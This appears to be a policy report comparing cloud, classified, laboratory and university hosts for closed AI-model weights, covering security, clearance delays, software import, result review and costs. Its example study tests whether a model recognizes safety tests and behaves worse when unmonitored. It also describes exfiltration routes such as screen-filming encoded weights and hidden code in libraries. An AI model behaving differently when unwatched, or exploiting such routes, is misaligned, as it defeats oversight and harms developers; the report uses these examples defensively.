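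*Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Bristol team follows the zones in NIST's guide and keeps them on separate networks. Users prove their identity in an access zone that runs in a public cloud and receive a certificate that gives them temporary access to the supercomputer. They then pass through gateway servers that only relay connections. Administrators have separate accounts and a separate network, and no account has control over everything. The security company NCC Group watches the logs around the clock. In an emergency, someone outside the Isambard team can cut off a suspicious user or close the gateway.

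This design would have made the 2020 attack much harder, because a stolen certificate soon stops working. But many outside users still run their own programs at full speed on the machine's hardware. Alam and colleagues say that the usual virtual-machine methods for separating cloud customers do not readily suit such a system. They also align Isambard-AI only with OFFICIAL, the lowest of Britain's three classification tiers, which covers everyday government work.

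Isambard-AI's published design has four operating areas, and none is set aside for closed weights. Bristol may have added one since 2024, so a depositor should ask. The AI Security Institute's use of the machine does not prove that such an area exists, because the institute can test a closed model through the developer's API while using Isambard-AI for other work.

In the United States, the National Science Foundation began the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers time on computers that agencies, universities and companies contribute. OpenAI and Anthropic offered access to their models through APIs, which leaves the weights with the companies. The National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department lead NAIRR Secure, a part of the pilot meant for research on sensitive data such as health records. The privacy rules for that work protect patients'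 data from unauthorized access, but do not address a foreign intelligence service trying to copy a model. A depositor interested in NAIRR Secure would need to ask which machine would hold the weights and whether its operator would accept an egress limit.

### The case for and against a university

Many of the people who study the internals of models already work at universities, publish routinely and know the software. Universities could adapt NDIF's service for closed weights, and Isambard-AI shows that a university team with enough money can build modern defenses and hire outside monitoring. Universities also have no weapons program that could take over the machine halfway through a project, and they can admit foreign researchers whom a classified site would turn away.

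A small, isolated cluster might protect weights quite well in any location. Two dozen chips in a locked room, with no connection to the campus network, would avoid most of the weaknesses of a shared supercomputer. If the university also installed hardware that limits outgoing data and admitted only a few known researchers, the cluster could plausibly reach SL3. That would be enough security for an older model that freely downloadable models already match.

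The main argument against hosting weights at a university is staffing. Bath had a strong team by Davenport's account, yet its response to the 2020 attack shows how thinly staffed such a team can be. The university had no incident response plan specific to its supercomputer. The manager was on paternity leave, so the work fell largely to one system administrator, a research software engineer and the university's IT security manager, with a mathematics professor in charge. The university's email system marked messages about the incident as spam. News of the attack reached ARCHER from Jülich through the German and then the British branch of an equipment supplier. A state that wanted a particular model would be much harder to defend against than the 2020 intruders, who moved to whichever center a stolen key would open.

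More money could fix some of this, and a depositor could insist on round-the-clock monitoring before delivering the weights. Insiders are a harder problem. A classified site can require clearances, which rest on government investigations of a person's finances, foreign contacts and past. A university can check references and criminal records, but it normally can't get such investigations for staff who do unclassified work. The year-old trillion-weight model needs SL4, and at a university its depositor would be relying on much weaker checks of the people who could reach the machines.

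## Whether researchers can work there: clearance, software and release of results

Government investigations make a classified site's staff more trustworthy, but they also determine which researchers can work there and how soon they can start. Researchers then need to get their software in and their results out, and the hosts that protect weights best are usually the slowest at both.

To compare the delays, suppose three researchers at a nonprofit want to know whether the year-old trillion-weight model can tell a safety test from an ordinary request, since a model that can might behave well only when tested. They record one layer's activations while the model reads 10,000 prompts, half of them tests, and train a probe to tell the two kinds apart. They then fine-tune a copy of the model to behave the same way in both cases, check whether the probe still works, and publish a paper and the probe.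 With an open model on their own machines, the experiments might take six weeks.

We assume the model is already running on four hosts: a FedRAMP High region, a Secret cloud region, a classified machine at a weapons laboratory, and a university enclave that follows SP 800-171. The FedRAMP High region and the university enclave are not secure enough for this model, but the same study would meet the same obstacles there with an older one.

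### Who may log in

In a FedRAMP High region, the host rents the machines and gives the researchers accounts. AWS requires the holder of a GovCloud account's master credentials to be a US citizen or permanent resident, but the host chooses the other users. FedRAMP's staff screening rules apply to the cloud provider, so the deposit agreement has to specify how the host checks researchers. Identity checks, references and a criminal record search might take a week or two. After that, the researchers can sign in from their own office with a second factor.

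A university enclave works much the same way. The project's lead researcher requests accounts, and the university's research security staff approve them after training and screening, probably within a month. An enclave built for export-controlled work may admit only "US persons", a legal category that includes citizens, permanent residents and some refugees, while an enclave for medical records usually has no such rule. Export law could also restrict access to the model itself, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it. The depositor's lawyers should settle that question before anyone applies for an account.

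Researchers need a personnel clearance to work in either classified setting. An agency or an employer with a facility clearance must sponsor them and show that their work requires it. They must also be US citizens, and employers have to inspect original or certified proof of citizenship. NISPPAC (2026), an advisory committee of officials and contractors on classified work in industry, was asked about allowing an electronic check instead. The researcher then fills in a long questionnaire, investigators check the answers, and an adjudicator decides whether to grant the clearance.

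| Clearance | Days from start to decision | Cases counted |
|---|---|---|
| Secret, contractors | 197 | All cases, 2026 |
| Top Secret, contractors | 243 | All cases, 2026 |
| Moderate risk (includes Secret), whole government | 85 | Fastest 90%, January to March 2026 |
| High risk (includes Top Secret), whole government | 148 | Fastest 90%, January to March 2026 |
| Secret, Energy Department | 96 | Average, January to March 2025 |
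| Top Secret, Energy Department | 144 to 174 | Fastest 90%, fiscal year 2024 |

The contractor figures are the most relevant to a nonprofit. ClearanceJobs, a job site for people with clearances, reported from a DCSA briefing that a Secret clearance takes 197 days, including 59 for the investigation and 117 for the decision afterward. DCSA had told NISPPAC in March that its work on the investigation backlog had shifted the backlog to adjudication, where 3,000 Top Secret and 9,000 Secret cases were waiting.

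The government-wide figures, from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) of the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal background checks, look better partly because they leave out the slowest tenth of cases. Even so, they are about twice the council's targets of 75 and 40 days. Waits could also get longer. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) puts pending DCSA investigations at 98,000 in January 2026 and more than 152,000 in the spring. The main report gives 121,000 for the same spring quarter, so the two documents apparently use different counting methods. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), by Congress's audit office, GAO, found significant reliability problems in the clearance data. A research team should plan around the longer figures.

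Weapons laboratories use the Energy Department's own clearances, L and Q. An L is roughly equivalent to Secret, and ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025) gives its processing time as 96 days. Secret information on weapons design generally requires a Q, which is close to Top Secret, so a user of Venado would probably need one. ClearanceJobs put the department's wait for Top Secret cases at 144 to 174 days. Applicants also take a drug test, according to the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Security*.

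People who already hold a clearance can start much sooner. A transfer within the War Department takes about two days, according to the Performance Accountability Council, and the Department of Energy does not require a new background review for someone with a current clearance from another agency. Few people today have both a clearance and interpretability skills, but a host could hire cleared people and teach them interpretability. The council also estimates that about 80% of the people the government vets start work on a preliminary decision. This is not a final clearance, and a host might let them do only unclassified preparation.

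An official told NISPPAC that 98% of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favorably, although people who expect a refusal probably don't apply. Most US citizens would therefore face a delay rather than a refusal, but a three-month fellowship would end before the clearance arrived.

Foreign nationals, including permanent residents who have lived in the United States for decades, face a much harder barrier. *Model access for third-parties* lists dozens of groups that might need access to frontier models, including Britain's AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and academic labs on both sides of the Atlantic. Many of their staff could not get a clearance. The government can grant a foreign national limited access to specific classified information, but only in rare cases where the person has an urgently needed skill, and never above Secret.

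The AI Security Institute could still gain access if the two governments agreed that American officials would accept British clearances for the project. This is plausible because the two countries already share a great deal of classified material, but it would help the institute's staff and not a university group in Oxford. Access would be harder for the EU's AI Office. The EU and the United States have had an agreement on protecting each other's classified information since 2007, but it covers exchanges of information and does not entitle European officials to accounts on American machines. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* noted that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects evaluators to receive versions of a model with minimal safeguards. A developer could not easily meet that expectation through a US classified host unless its evaluators were cleared Americans.

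### Getting software onto the machine

*Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, recommends air-gapped AI for defense and research laboratories because isolation keeps an organization's data under its own control. Isolation also cuts researchers off from their software sources.

The example study needs PyTorch, a library for writing and training neural networks, and a tool such as NNsight for reading activations. Each depends on many smaller packages. On an ordinary laptop, one command downloads them all within minutes. On a disconnected network, the process usually looks like this:

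1. The researchers list every package they need, with its exact version, including the packages that those packages depend on.
2. Staff download them on a connected machine, check that nobody has altered them, and scan them for malicious code and known flaws.
3. A security officer decides whether each one may run on the system.
4. Trained staff carry the files in on a disc, or send them through a device that passes data only inward.
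5. Staff put them in an internal library from which researchers can install them.

If the researchers forget one package, the process starts again. Version conflicts cause more trouble. A new analysis tool may need a newer version of PyTorch, which may need a newer driver for the AI chips, and then everyone else on the machine has to use that driver too.

The government publishes waiting times for clearances but apparently not for software approvals. A reasonable guess is that a classified site takes one to four weeks to approve a well-known library, and longer for a graduate student's new tool. The closest official figure is the 64 days that DCSA reported to NISPPAC as its average time to assess and authorize a whole classified system in industry. A large enough software change could lead to a similar review.

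PyTorch's developers release a new version every few months, and interpretability tools change even faster. If staff update the internal library four times a year, its contents will be on average about six weeks old plus the approval time. Older versions also keep their security flaws, although an attacker who can't reach the network has fewer chances to exploit them.

A FedRAMP High region or a university can move faster because its staff can copy packages from the internet through an automatic scanner, perhaps within a day or two. Researchers should not be able to download anything directly into the weight enclave, so they would still need an internal package library. But the host sets its own approval rules and can change them when they prove too slow.

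Disconnection also takes away the commercial AI coding assistants that many researchers now use. A host could replace them with the deposited model, much as Los Alamos lets its scientists use o3, but this would be a mistake in the example study. Researchers would be running the model's code alongside its weights while trying to find out whether its good behavior is genuine. A small open model would be a safer assistant.

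### Approved code and exploratory research

Once the software is in place, the team's first program runs the model on the prompts, about 5 million tokens, and stores 100 GB of activations inside the enclave. A second program trains the probe on these activations. The fine-tuning program writes a new 2 TB copy of the model, which the host's staff have to record. The agreement should specify who approves fine-tuning. The host could approve routine runs within a day or two and refer to the depositor only those that use dangerous training data.

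How long the work takes depends mainly on how the host reviews code. Suppose the team tries 40 versions of its programs, with different layers, prompts and ways of averaging the activations. If they can code interactively, that takes a few days. If a reviewer needs two working days for each version, it takes 16 weeks, which stretches six weeks of experiments to about five months.

This delay comes from rules like the SL5 draft's ban on interactive coding in weight enclaves, not from classification. A FedRAMP High region that adopted the ban would be as slow as a weapons laboratory. At government sites, researchers must also wait for a clearance.

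A fixed set of tools that staff check once would shorten the delay and cover the example study, but not every kind of research. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, reviewed earlier research and interviewed AI researchers, and found that the access they needed varied greatly by research area. Their proposed solution was also an API, designed for research. But a researcher inventing a new training method needs to write code that the API's designers did not anticipate.

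Debugging on an open model first might cut 40 reviews to ten, though not to one, because the closed model will behave differently.

The other option is to let researchers write any code they like inside the enclave, and rely on the egress limit to keep them from sending the model out and on staff to check every file that leaves. That is enough for an older model, but at SL4 a state might hide code in an imported library, so a second defense is worth some lost time.

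### Taking results out

Unclassified weights can sit on a classified system without becoming classified. However, staff treat anything copied from the system as classified until a trained reviewer decides otherwise, because a file could have picked up other people's classified data by mistake. Staff then move the approved file to an unclassified machine, usually on a new disc.

Tables and graphs are easy to review because a person can read them, but a probe is harder. The one in the example is a list of 10,000 numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them whether they contain a hidden message. A reviewer might have to rerun the program that produced the probe. The researchers and the host should agree on a review method before the experiments begin, because otherwise the team could finish its study and be unable to release the probe.

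The paper then needs its own review. At a weapons laboratory, staff check it for classified and export-controlled information, and papers that pass at Los Alamos carry a number beginning with "LA-UR". A long-standing Defense Department contract clause requires contractors to ask permission at least 10 business days before releasing information about their work. The clause exempts projects that the contracting officer has declared in writing to be fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. A team should ask for that declaration at the start. Altogether, releasing results from a classified setting probably takes two to six weeks.

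No official has to review results from a FedRAMP High region or a university enclave unless a government contract requires it. The host still has to check them for pieces of the weights and for dangerous details, such as a prompt that reliably produces instructions for a weapon. The depositor will want to check them too. Universities commonly give industrial sponsors 30 to 60 days to review a paper, which is a reasonable starting point for a deposit in any of the four settings.

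### Unwelcome findings

The team might find that the model does recognize tests and behaves worse when it detects no monitoring. The executive order that has governed classification since 2009 forbids officials to classify information to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment, but it allows them to classify the vulnerabilities of systems related to national security if disclosure could cause damage. The team's finding could fit that description if a weapons laboratory or a military network used the same model. Officials could then withhold it in good faith, and researchers who published it anyway could be prosecuted. The rules may change, since questions submitted to NISPPAC in March referred to a White House-led review of the order.

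Officials would have much weaker grounds for classifying the same finding if it came from a private host, because the order applies only to information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. Pressure not to publish would instead come from the depositor, whose product the paper criticizes.

An evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill may hold back results or complaints even when no rule requires it. In *Model access for third-parties*, a METR employee said that it would be unreasonable for developers to stop METR from publishing without a good reason, and that the group's reports always say which version of a model it tested. Commenters disagreed about whether evaluators should keep quiet about special access. One thought silence was reasonable because the news might bring developers many similar requests, while others objected strongly to evaluators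 giving up the right to complain.

A deposit agreement can reduce this risk by limiting the depositor's objections to a short list, such as leaked weights, security details and dangerous instructions, and by treating silence after 30 days as consent. The depositor could ask for cuts but could not block a paper, and an outside reviewer would settle disputes. Researchers could also publish their question and method before the experiment, so that readers would notice if the results never appeared. The METR employee suggested that an evaluator could demand this. A host on a classified system can't promise all this, because a contract with a researcher does not bind the officials who decide what is classified.

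### A secure reading room

*Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* (Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, 2024) proposes giving outside auditors full access in a guarded room. A SCIF, or sensitive compartmented information facility, is a room that meets the intelligence agencies' ICD 705 rules. Visitors hand over their phones and bags, and guards inspect the room for hidden devices. Auditors could work however they liked inside but could not bring paper or drives in or out.

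The proposal was a response to leaks by people who had legitimate copies. In January 2024 a model with 70 billion weights, made by the French developer Mistral, leaked. Reports suggested that the company had shared the full model with a few others and that an employee of one of them had released it. Volkov and colleagues thought developers might react by allowing only API access, which would stop such leaks but also prevent good audits.

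The idea suits a deposit because the weights are not classified. A private host could build such a room without a government sponsor and admit researchers of any nationality the depositor accepted. It would also avoid official accreditation, which contractors told NISPPAC takes 12 to 18 months, but no official would inspect the room.

The main objection is that the room does not protect the machines. Volkov and colleagues recognized that a room would need either computers inside it or a link to computers elsewhere. If the cluster is in another city, the host has to protect the cluster and the line to the same standard as the room. In that case, the room stops a dishonest visitor but does little against a state that attacks the cluster directly.

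Lost productivity is another objection, and Volkov and colleagues left open whether the loss would be 20%, a factor of two or a factor of ten. At those rates, the six-week study could take anywhere from seven and a half weeks to more than a year. The loss probably depends on whether the room has the researchers' usual software and is close to where they live.

Volkov and colleagues also suggested sharing existing SCIFs, including those at universities. This would avoid new construction but lose much of the benefit. SCIFs are accredited for classified work, so uncleared visitors would normally need an escort, and the agency responsible for the room would have to agree to the new use.

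Their milder alternative is a locked-down laptop with no usable ports, which connects to the research system and shows only that system's screen. Software would monitor for unusual activity and lock the laptop remotely. A researcher at home could still film the screen. A program could fill it with machine-readable codes, holding perhaps 15 kilobytes at a time. At ten screens a second, a phone could capture the whole 2 TB model in about five months. That rate is 20 times the 60 kbit/s egress limit suggested earlier for this model, so enforcing the limit in hardware would prevent the theft, but it would leave researchers with little more than a text terminal.

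The laptop is probably good enough for an older model. For a model that needs SL4, the best version of the proposal is a room at the host's site, beside the machines, where researchers can explore freely and staff check what the researchers take out. The host would still have to screen imported software, because hidden code in a library can help someone steal the weights without entering the room.

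### The four settings compared

The table's clearance times come from the official figures above, and the other times are estimates. The last row assumes that staff prepare the software while researchers wait for accounts, that the government and the depositor review the paper at the same time, and that researchers can code interactively. Reviewing every program would add about 16 weeks in any of the four settings.

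| | FedRAMP High region | Secret cloud region | Laboratory classified machine | University enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may log in | Anyone the host and depositor accept | Sponsored US citizens with a Secret clearance | Sponsored US citizens, probably with a Q clearance | Anyone the university and depositor accept, but only US persons in some enclaves |
| Wait for an account | 1 to 2 weeks | About 6.5 months | About 5 to 6 months | 2 to 4 weeks |
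| Researchers excluded | Few, unless export law applies | Foreign nationals, UK and EU institutes without a government agreement, short-term fellows | The same groups | Foreign nationals in some enclaves |
| Who approves software | Host | Host's security officer, under government rules | Laboratory's security staff | University's security staff |
| Wait for a new library | 1 to 2 days | 1 to 4 weeks | 1 to 4 weeks | A few days |
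| Who reviews results | Host and depositor | Host, contracting officer and depositor | Laboratory and depositor | University and depositor |
| Time for review | 30 to 60 days | 30 to 60 days | 30 to 60 days | 30 to 60 days |
| Who could block an unwelcome finding | Depositor, if the agreement allows it | Government, and depositor if the agreement allows it | Government, and depositor if the agreement allows it | Depositor, if the agreement allows it |
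| From application to publication | 3 to 4 months | 9 to 10 months | 7 to 9 months | 3 to 4 months |

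## Cost and time to open each kind of host

The host usually keeps paying for the machines while researchers wait for a clearance or a code review. Machine rent is the easiest cost to look up, but security staff can cost about as much for a small deposit of model weights.

### A formula for the budget

A depositor can estimate the yearly cost of any host with one sum:

*Yearly cost = (accelerators × hours × price per accelerator-hour) + security staff + assessment + building work + research support*

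Assessment means paying independent experts to examine the host's system. Building work covers rooms, locks, power and cooling. Research support covers the engineers who install software and help researchers use the machines. The host pays for building work and most of the assessment once, so a depositor should spread those costs over the years the deposit will last. If the host buys its hardware, the part in brackets becomes the purchase price divided by the years of use, plus electricity.

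A research hour is an hour in which the machines are running an experiment. The cost per research hour is the yearly cost divided by 8,760 hours and then by the share of time the machines are in use. At the same yearly cost, a host in use 20% of the time pays four times as much per research hour as one in use 80% of the time.

### The machines a trillion-weight model needs

At 2 bytes per weight, the model needs 2 TB of accelerator memory. Nvidia's H200 accelerator has 141 GB, so two servers with eight H200s each have 2.26 TB in total. That leaves about 250 GB for working memory, including activations and cached data from tokens already processed. The probe study in the previous section would probably fit.

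Newer servers have more memory. One with eight of Nvidia's B200 accelerators has 1,440 GB (AWS, 2026), and one with eight B300s has 2.1 TB (AWS, 2026). A single B300 server could hold the model, but only just, leaving too little memory for comfortable research.

Fine-tuning needs much more memory. If researchers adjust every weight, the usual method stores four numbers per weight, which are the weight itself, its gradient and two running averages. At 2 bytes each, that comes to 8 TB, or six B200 servers. Another method needs less memory because it trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and it would probably fit on two servers. A sensible plan is to have two servers for the whole period and six for the few weeks when researchers fine-tune every weight. A cloud customer can rent the extra four for those weeks, while a university with two servers of its own would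 have to buy or borrow them.

### A year of accelerators at current prices

Amazon publishes comparable prices for its commercial regions and for GovCloud. The rental figures below come from *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* as of August 2026, and the page is due for an update in October. A Capacity Block reserves accelerators for a fixed period.

| Where | Machines | Price per hour | One year | Per research hour, 20% use | Per research hour, 80% use |
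|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial region | Two H200 servers | $109.84 | $962,000 | $549 | $137 |
| Commercial region | Two B200 servers | $197.68 | $1.73 million | $988 | $247 |
| GovCloud | Two B200 servers | $205.92 | $1.80 million | $1,030 | $257 |
| GovCloud | One B300 server | $117.00 | $1.02 million | $585 | $146 |
| University, bought | Two H200 servers | About $30 | $263,000 | $150 | $38 |

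GovCloud costs only about 4% more than a commercial region for the same machines. But AWS lists no H200 servers for reservation in GovCloud, so a host there has to rent newer, more expensive servers. Two of those cost nearly twice as much as the H200 pair in the table and more than twice as much as AWS's cheapest H200 pair, an older server type that rents for $95.52 an hour in its Ohio and Oregon regions.

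The university row is an estimate based on a purchase by the Texas A&M University System. *Texas A&M System Triples Supercomputing Capacity* reports that the system agreed to pay $45 million for machines with 760 accelerators of the H200 generation. That is 95 servers with eight accelerators each, at about $474,000 per server. Two servers would cost $947,000, or $237,000 a year over four years. Electricity for both adds about $26,000 a year, assuming each server uses 10 kilowatts plus another 5 for cooling, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

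Other evidence suggests that this price is somewhat high. IntuitionLabs' *NVIDIA H100 Price 2026* (2025), a consultancy's buying guide revised in October 2026, puts an H200 server at about $315,000. EdScoop's *University of Florida to buy $24M supercomputer* reports that the trustees approved the $24 million purchase, and University of Florida (2024) describes 63 servers with the newer B200. If the $24 million covers all of them, each cost about $381,000. Florida buys through a partnership with Nvidia, so other universities may not get the same price. Nvidia publishes no list prices for these servers, and a small buyer will probably have to negotiate.

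Buying two H200 servers costs about as much as reserving them from Amazon for a year. A university that expects to keep a deposit for two or three years saves a lot by buying, and it can use the servers for other work afterward. It also takes on the risk that they become too small or too slow for the next model.

A host that rents accelerators from AWS can book them at most eight weeks ahead and for at most six months, and it pays for the whole reservation at booking (AWS, 2026). A year takes two reservations, and the host can't secure the second until about four months into the first. It pays the price that applies on the day it books each one. An AWS example prices a server with eight older H100 accelerators at $31.46 an hour in March 2025. The same server cost $41.53 an hour in August 2026, 32% more.

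Longer commitments can be cheaper. Holori's *p5en.48xlarge*, a price-tracking page from February 2026, lists an H200 server at $39.88 an hour with a one-year commitment and $63.30 without one. At the lower rate, two servers would cost about $699,000 a year. The commitment provides a discount but does not guarantee that a server will be available when the host needs one. Smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI charge even less. IntuitionLabs cites an index price of $3.43 per H200 hour in October 2026, about half of Amazon's reserved rate. But the depositor would have to check such a company's security from the beginning.

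Slow reviews are expensive on rented machines. The six-week study would cost about $208,000 on two B200 servers in GovCloud. If the host reviewed every program and the study took 22 weeks, the same experiments would cost $761,000. The difference, about $550,000, would pay for several extra reviewers. Alternatively, the host could release the servers between rounds and reload the weights each time, provided it could rent the servers again.

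### Security staff and research support

Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five full-time employees after allowing for leave. At an assumed $200,000 each, including benefits and overhead, that is $1 million a year. A rule that two people must always be present, as in the SL5 draft, would double the cost. These costs barely depend on the number of accelerators, so guarding takes up a larger share of a small deposit's budget.

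A host can reduce its staffing cost by sharing staff. The rent for GovCloud covers Amazon's guards and data center technicians, and a weapons laboratory already has its own. The Isambard-AI team in Bristol pays an outside company to watch its logs. But someone still has to understand the system, approve unusual requests and check outgoing files. One engineer to support researchers would add roughly $200,000.

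### The price of an authorization or assessment

For *Cloud Security* (2024), GAO, Congress's audit office, asked six agencies and 13 cloud providers what their FedRAMP authorizations from 2020 to 2022 had cost. Eight providers gave estimates, which ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and totaled about $12.4 million. Agencies' estimates were mostly between $69,000 and $400,000 for each service they sponsored, with one as high as $706,000.

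The estimates vary so much partly because the organizations counted different things. One provider's figure of $367,000 covered only its outside assessor. A small business's figure of $3 million also covered its own labor, contractors and changes to its systems. Several organizations had no figures. GAO also did not separate the High baseline from the less demanding ones, so the cost of FedRAMP High is probably toward the top of the range.

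GSA (2025), the agency that runs FedRAMP, announced that it had cut the time for an authorization from over a year to about five weeks. However, FedRAMP (2025) had described those five weeks as the typical time to review a submission, and by September 2025 FedRAMP (2025) reported a final review of under 30 days. Neither figure includes the months a provider spends building its controls, hiring an assessor and fixing what the assessor finds. Providers also told GAO that they had trouble finding an agency to sponsor them.

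FedRAMP has been testing a more automated process, but by March 2026 it had completed pilots only for the Low and Moderate levels. It also proposed a temporary route that doesn't require a sponsor. To use it, a provider would need a full assessment and a complete submission by December 16, 2026, according to Mondaq's *FedRAMP issues final proposed changes to cloud authorization process*. A new host could hardly meet that date.

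Most deposits can avoid the authorization process because the cloud region is already authorized. A nonprofit using that region needs only a private assessment of the part it built. The $367,000 bill is a rough upper guide to the cost, because it covered the assessment of a whole commercial service. The host will also need a smaller check each year and another whenever it changes the enclave.

### Opening a university enclave or a secure room

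Universities seldom publish what their enclaves cost, and the hardware contracts they do publish leave out much of the work. Texas A&M is paying separately for installation and data center upgrades. CivicIQ (2026), which tracks public contracts, lists a Mississippi State University purchase of either $6.3 million or $9.6 million "plus any pre-shipment price increases", with later maintenance under a separate agreement. A university should budget for both the price increases and the maintenance.

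Certification is a smaller expense. When the Defense Department wrote its rule for CMMC, the program that checks contractors' security, it estimated that an outside Level 2 assessment would cost an organization roughly $105,000 to $118,000 over three years. The estimate assumes the organization already has the required controls, and a university starting from an ordinary cluster could easily spend more on putting them in place than on the assessment.

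CDW's *NVIDIA DGX B200 8X180GB Server with Full 3-Year Support*, a reseller's listing, gave a delivery time of four to six weeks or more. Larger systems take longer. Purdue University's trustees approved its Anvil supercomputer in August 2020, and the university expected to open it the following year. A two-server enclave in an existing machine room might take an estimated six to twelve months, including time for policies, staffing and an assessment.

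Secure rooms are harder to price because so much depends on the building. Thiergart and colleagues' draft requires soundproofed walls, entrances with two interlocking doors, conditioned power and alarmed conduits for cables between buildings. They also write that which of the intelligence agencies' rules are necessary depends on the threat. A host worried only about stolen weights might save money on soundproofing, since 2 TB is too much data to pass on in conversation, but a host that must also protect the developer's methods could not.

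*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. This favors building a new room over converting an existing one, if the host has a choice. No official price per square meter exists, so a depositor needs quotes from builders for the actual site. A private host can skip official accreditation, which takes a year or more, if the depositor accepts an independent inspection.

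The table combines these figures for the first year. It assumes one person always on duty, one support engineer, the machines priced earlier and no extra servers for fine-tuning.

| | GovCloud, two B200 servers | University enclave, two H200 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | $1.80 million | $0.97 million, including electricity |
| Security staff | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Assessment | About $0.37 million | About $0.12 million |
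| Building work | Mostly in the rent | No published figure |
| Research support | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |
| First-year total | About $3.4 million | About $2.3 million plus building work |
| Per research hour, 20% and 80% use | About $1,920 and $480 | About $1,310 and $330, plus building work |
| Each later year | About $3.0 million plus a yearly check | About $1.2 million |
| Time to open (estimate) | 3 to 6 months | 6 to 12 months |

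The university looks cheaper mainly because it owns its machines. But to reach even SL3, it would need to spend a good part of the difference on a hardware egress limit, isolation from the campus network and better staff screening.

### Prices that nobody publishes

Classified regions are the largest gap in the price data. AWS's price list includes GovCloud but no Secret or Top Secret region. Microsoft's *Unlocking New Possibilities* (2025) announced H200 accelerators in the company's Secret and Top Secret clouds but gave no price and told customers to contact their account team. GovCloud's 4% premium can't be used to estimate classified prices, because a classified region has cleared staff, separate networks and fewer customers to share the fixed costs.

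A tenant in a Secret region also pays for things the accelerator price leaves out, including its own secure facility and a private line. To budget reliably, a depositor needs a written quote that lists the accelerators, storage, private connection and support separately, and should ask whether the provider requires a minimum commitment.

National laboratories don't publish a price for hosting a company's weights, and the cost of OpenAI's agreement to run o3 on Venado isn't public. The extra expense may have been modest because the laboratory already owned the machine and employed the guards, but the government paid for both over many years. The Department of Energy might charge an outside safety group a share of those costs or nothing, depending on whether it considers the project part of its mission.

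### Who pays

An agency that acts as host can pay from its own budget and provide both a sponsor for classified work and an official who can accept the risk. But Congress sets that budget each year, and a new administration might not want the project. Agencies also spend their own money on security reviews, according to GAO's figures. The Department of Veterans Affairs estimated about $380,000 for each of the 27 cloud services it sponsored. An agency hosting weights would also pay for staff and accelerators.

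The developer is the most obvious payer. A few million dollars a year is small compared with what it spends to train a model, and the deposit exists mostly so that its product can be examined. However, a host that depends on the developer's money may find it hard to publish unfavorable findings. The developer could reduce this problem by paying several years in advance into an account it does not control.

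Research grants leave the host more independent of the developer, but they usually fund a particular project or piece of equipment. Grants from the federal weather and agriculture agencies, NOAA and USDA, are paying for the machines at Mississippi State, so the university could not simply use them to host a developer's weights. A foundation might be more flexible, but it would have to agree to pay for guards and assessors for years, and funders tend to prefer buying hardware or paying researchers.

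Donated servers also need electricity, staff and, after three or four years, replacement. Chris Malachowsky, a co-founder of Nvidia, donated part of the 2021 version of the University of Florida's AI supercomputer, and by December 2024 the university was replacing those machines.

| Who pays | What they would most easily cover | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Agency budget | Staff, classified space, security reviews | Yearly funding and changes of policy |
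| Developer | Everything | Influence over research and publication |
| Research grant | Machines, researchers' salaries | Ends with the project, seldom covers guards |
| Free allocation on a public machine | Accelerator hours | No dedicated machines or protection for weights |

### Why a free allocation is not a free host

Researchers can get time on many public supercomputers for free. The Associated Press (2020) reported that the National Science Foundation would provide $10 million for Anvil, plus further money for its operation and user support. Anvil was to join a national network that served tens of thousands of researchers. They can use it for free because taxpayers bought the machine and pay its staff.

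An allocation gives a project hours on shared machines. It does not include a weight enclave, an egress limit, dedicated guards, or an assessor. The center could add these, but someone would have to pay for them, and the restrictions would inconvenience other users if they applied to the whole machine. An allocation therefore saves only the cost of the accelerators, and the other costs of a $3 million deposit remain.

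Keeping the model loaded also uses up an allocation quickly. Reserving sixteen accelerators for a year takes about 140,000 accelerator-hours. If researchers used them 20% of the time, about 112,000 of those hours would be idle while other scientists waited. Most centers would rather have the project load the weights for each job. That saves hours, but the weights then stay on shared storage and pass through different servers each time, which a depositor should not accept for a valuable model.

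Queues slow the work as well. A job that needs two whole servers can start only when both are free, so it often waits longer than a small one. If the team from the earlier study tries 40 versions of its programs, each waiting overnight and depending on the result of the last, the work takes 40 working days, compared with a few days on a reserved machine. A center can reserve servers for a project, but then it must charge for idle hours or take them from other users. Anyone offering a free allocation should say in writing whether it includes a reservation.

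### Whether the newest accelerators are available

Government regions no longer always get new accelerators last. B200 servers reached GovCloud's western region in May 2026. Amazon brought B300 servers to Northern Virginia that same month, and AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances are now available in the US East* (2026) already listed GovCloud's eastern region as having them.

The choice of servers in GovCloud is still narrower. CloudPrice's *GovCloud (US-East)*, a page on a price-tracking site, listed 561 of Amazon's 1,424 server types there in June 2026. Amazon also offered its largest reservable systems, with 36 or 72 B200 accelerators linked together, only in Dallas. A two-server deposit doesn't need a system that large, but researchers who wanted to fine-tune the full model on a single linked system would have to do so outside GovCloud.

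Classified regions are probably further behind. Microsoft announced H200s there in December 2025, a year after Amazon began renting them commercially, according to RunsOn's *p5en EC2 instance family*, a tracker page with some unchecked text. H200s are adequate for studying a year-old model, but getting 16 of them for months is harder, because agencies with urgent work use the same pool and Microsoft does not say how many there are.

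Universities can buy recent machines if they have the money. Texas Tech University (2026) was one of the first to order a system with 72 linked B300 accelerators, whose combined memory of about 19 TB would be enough to fine-tune the whole trillion-weight model. The next generation costs much more than a deposit of weights could justify. Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* reports quotes of $5 million to $7 million per rack.

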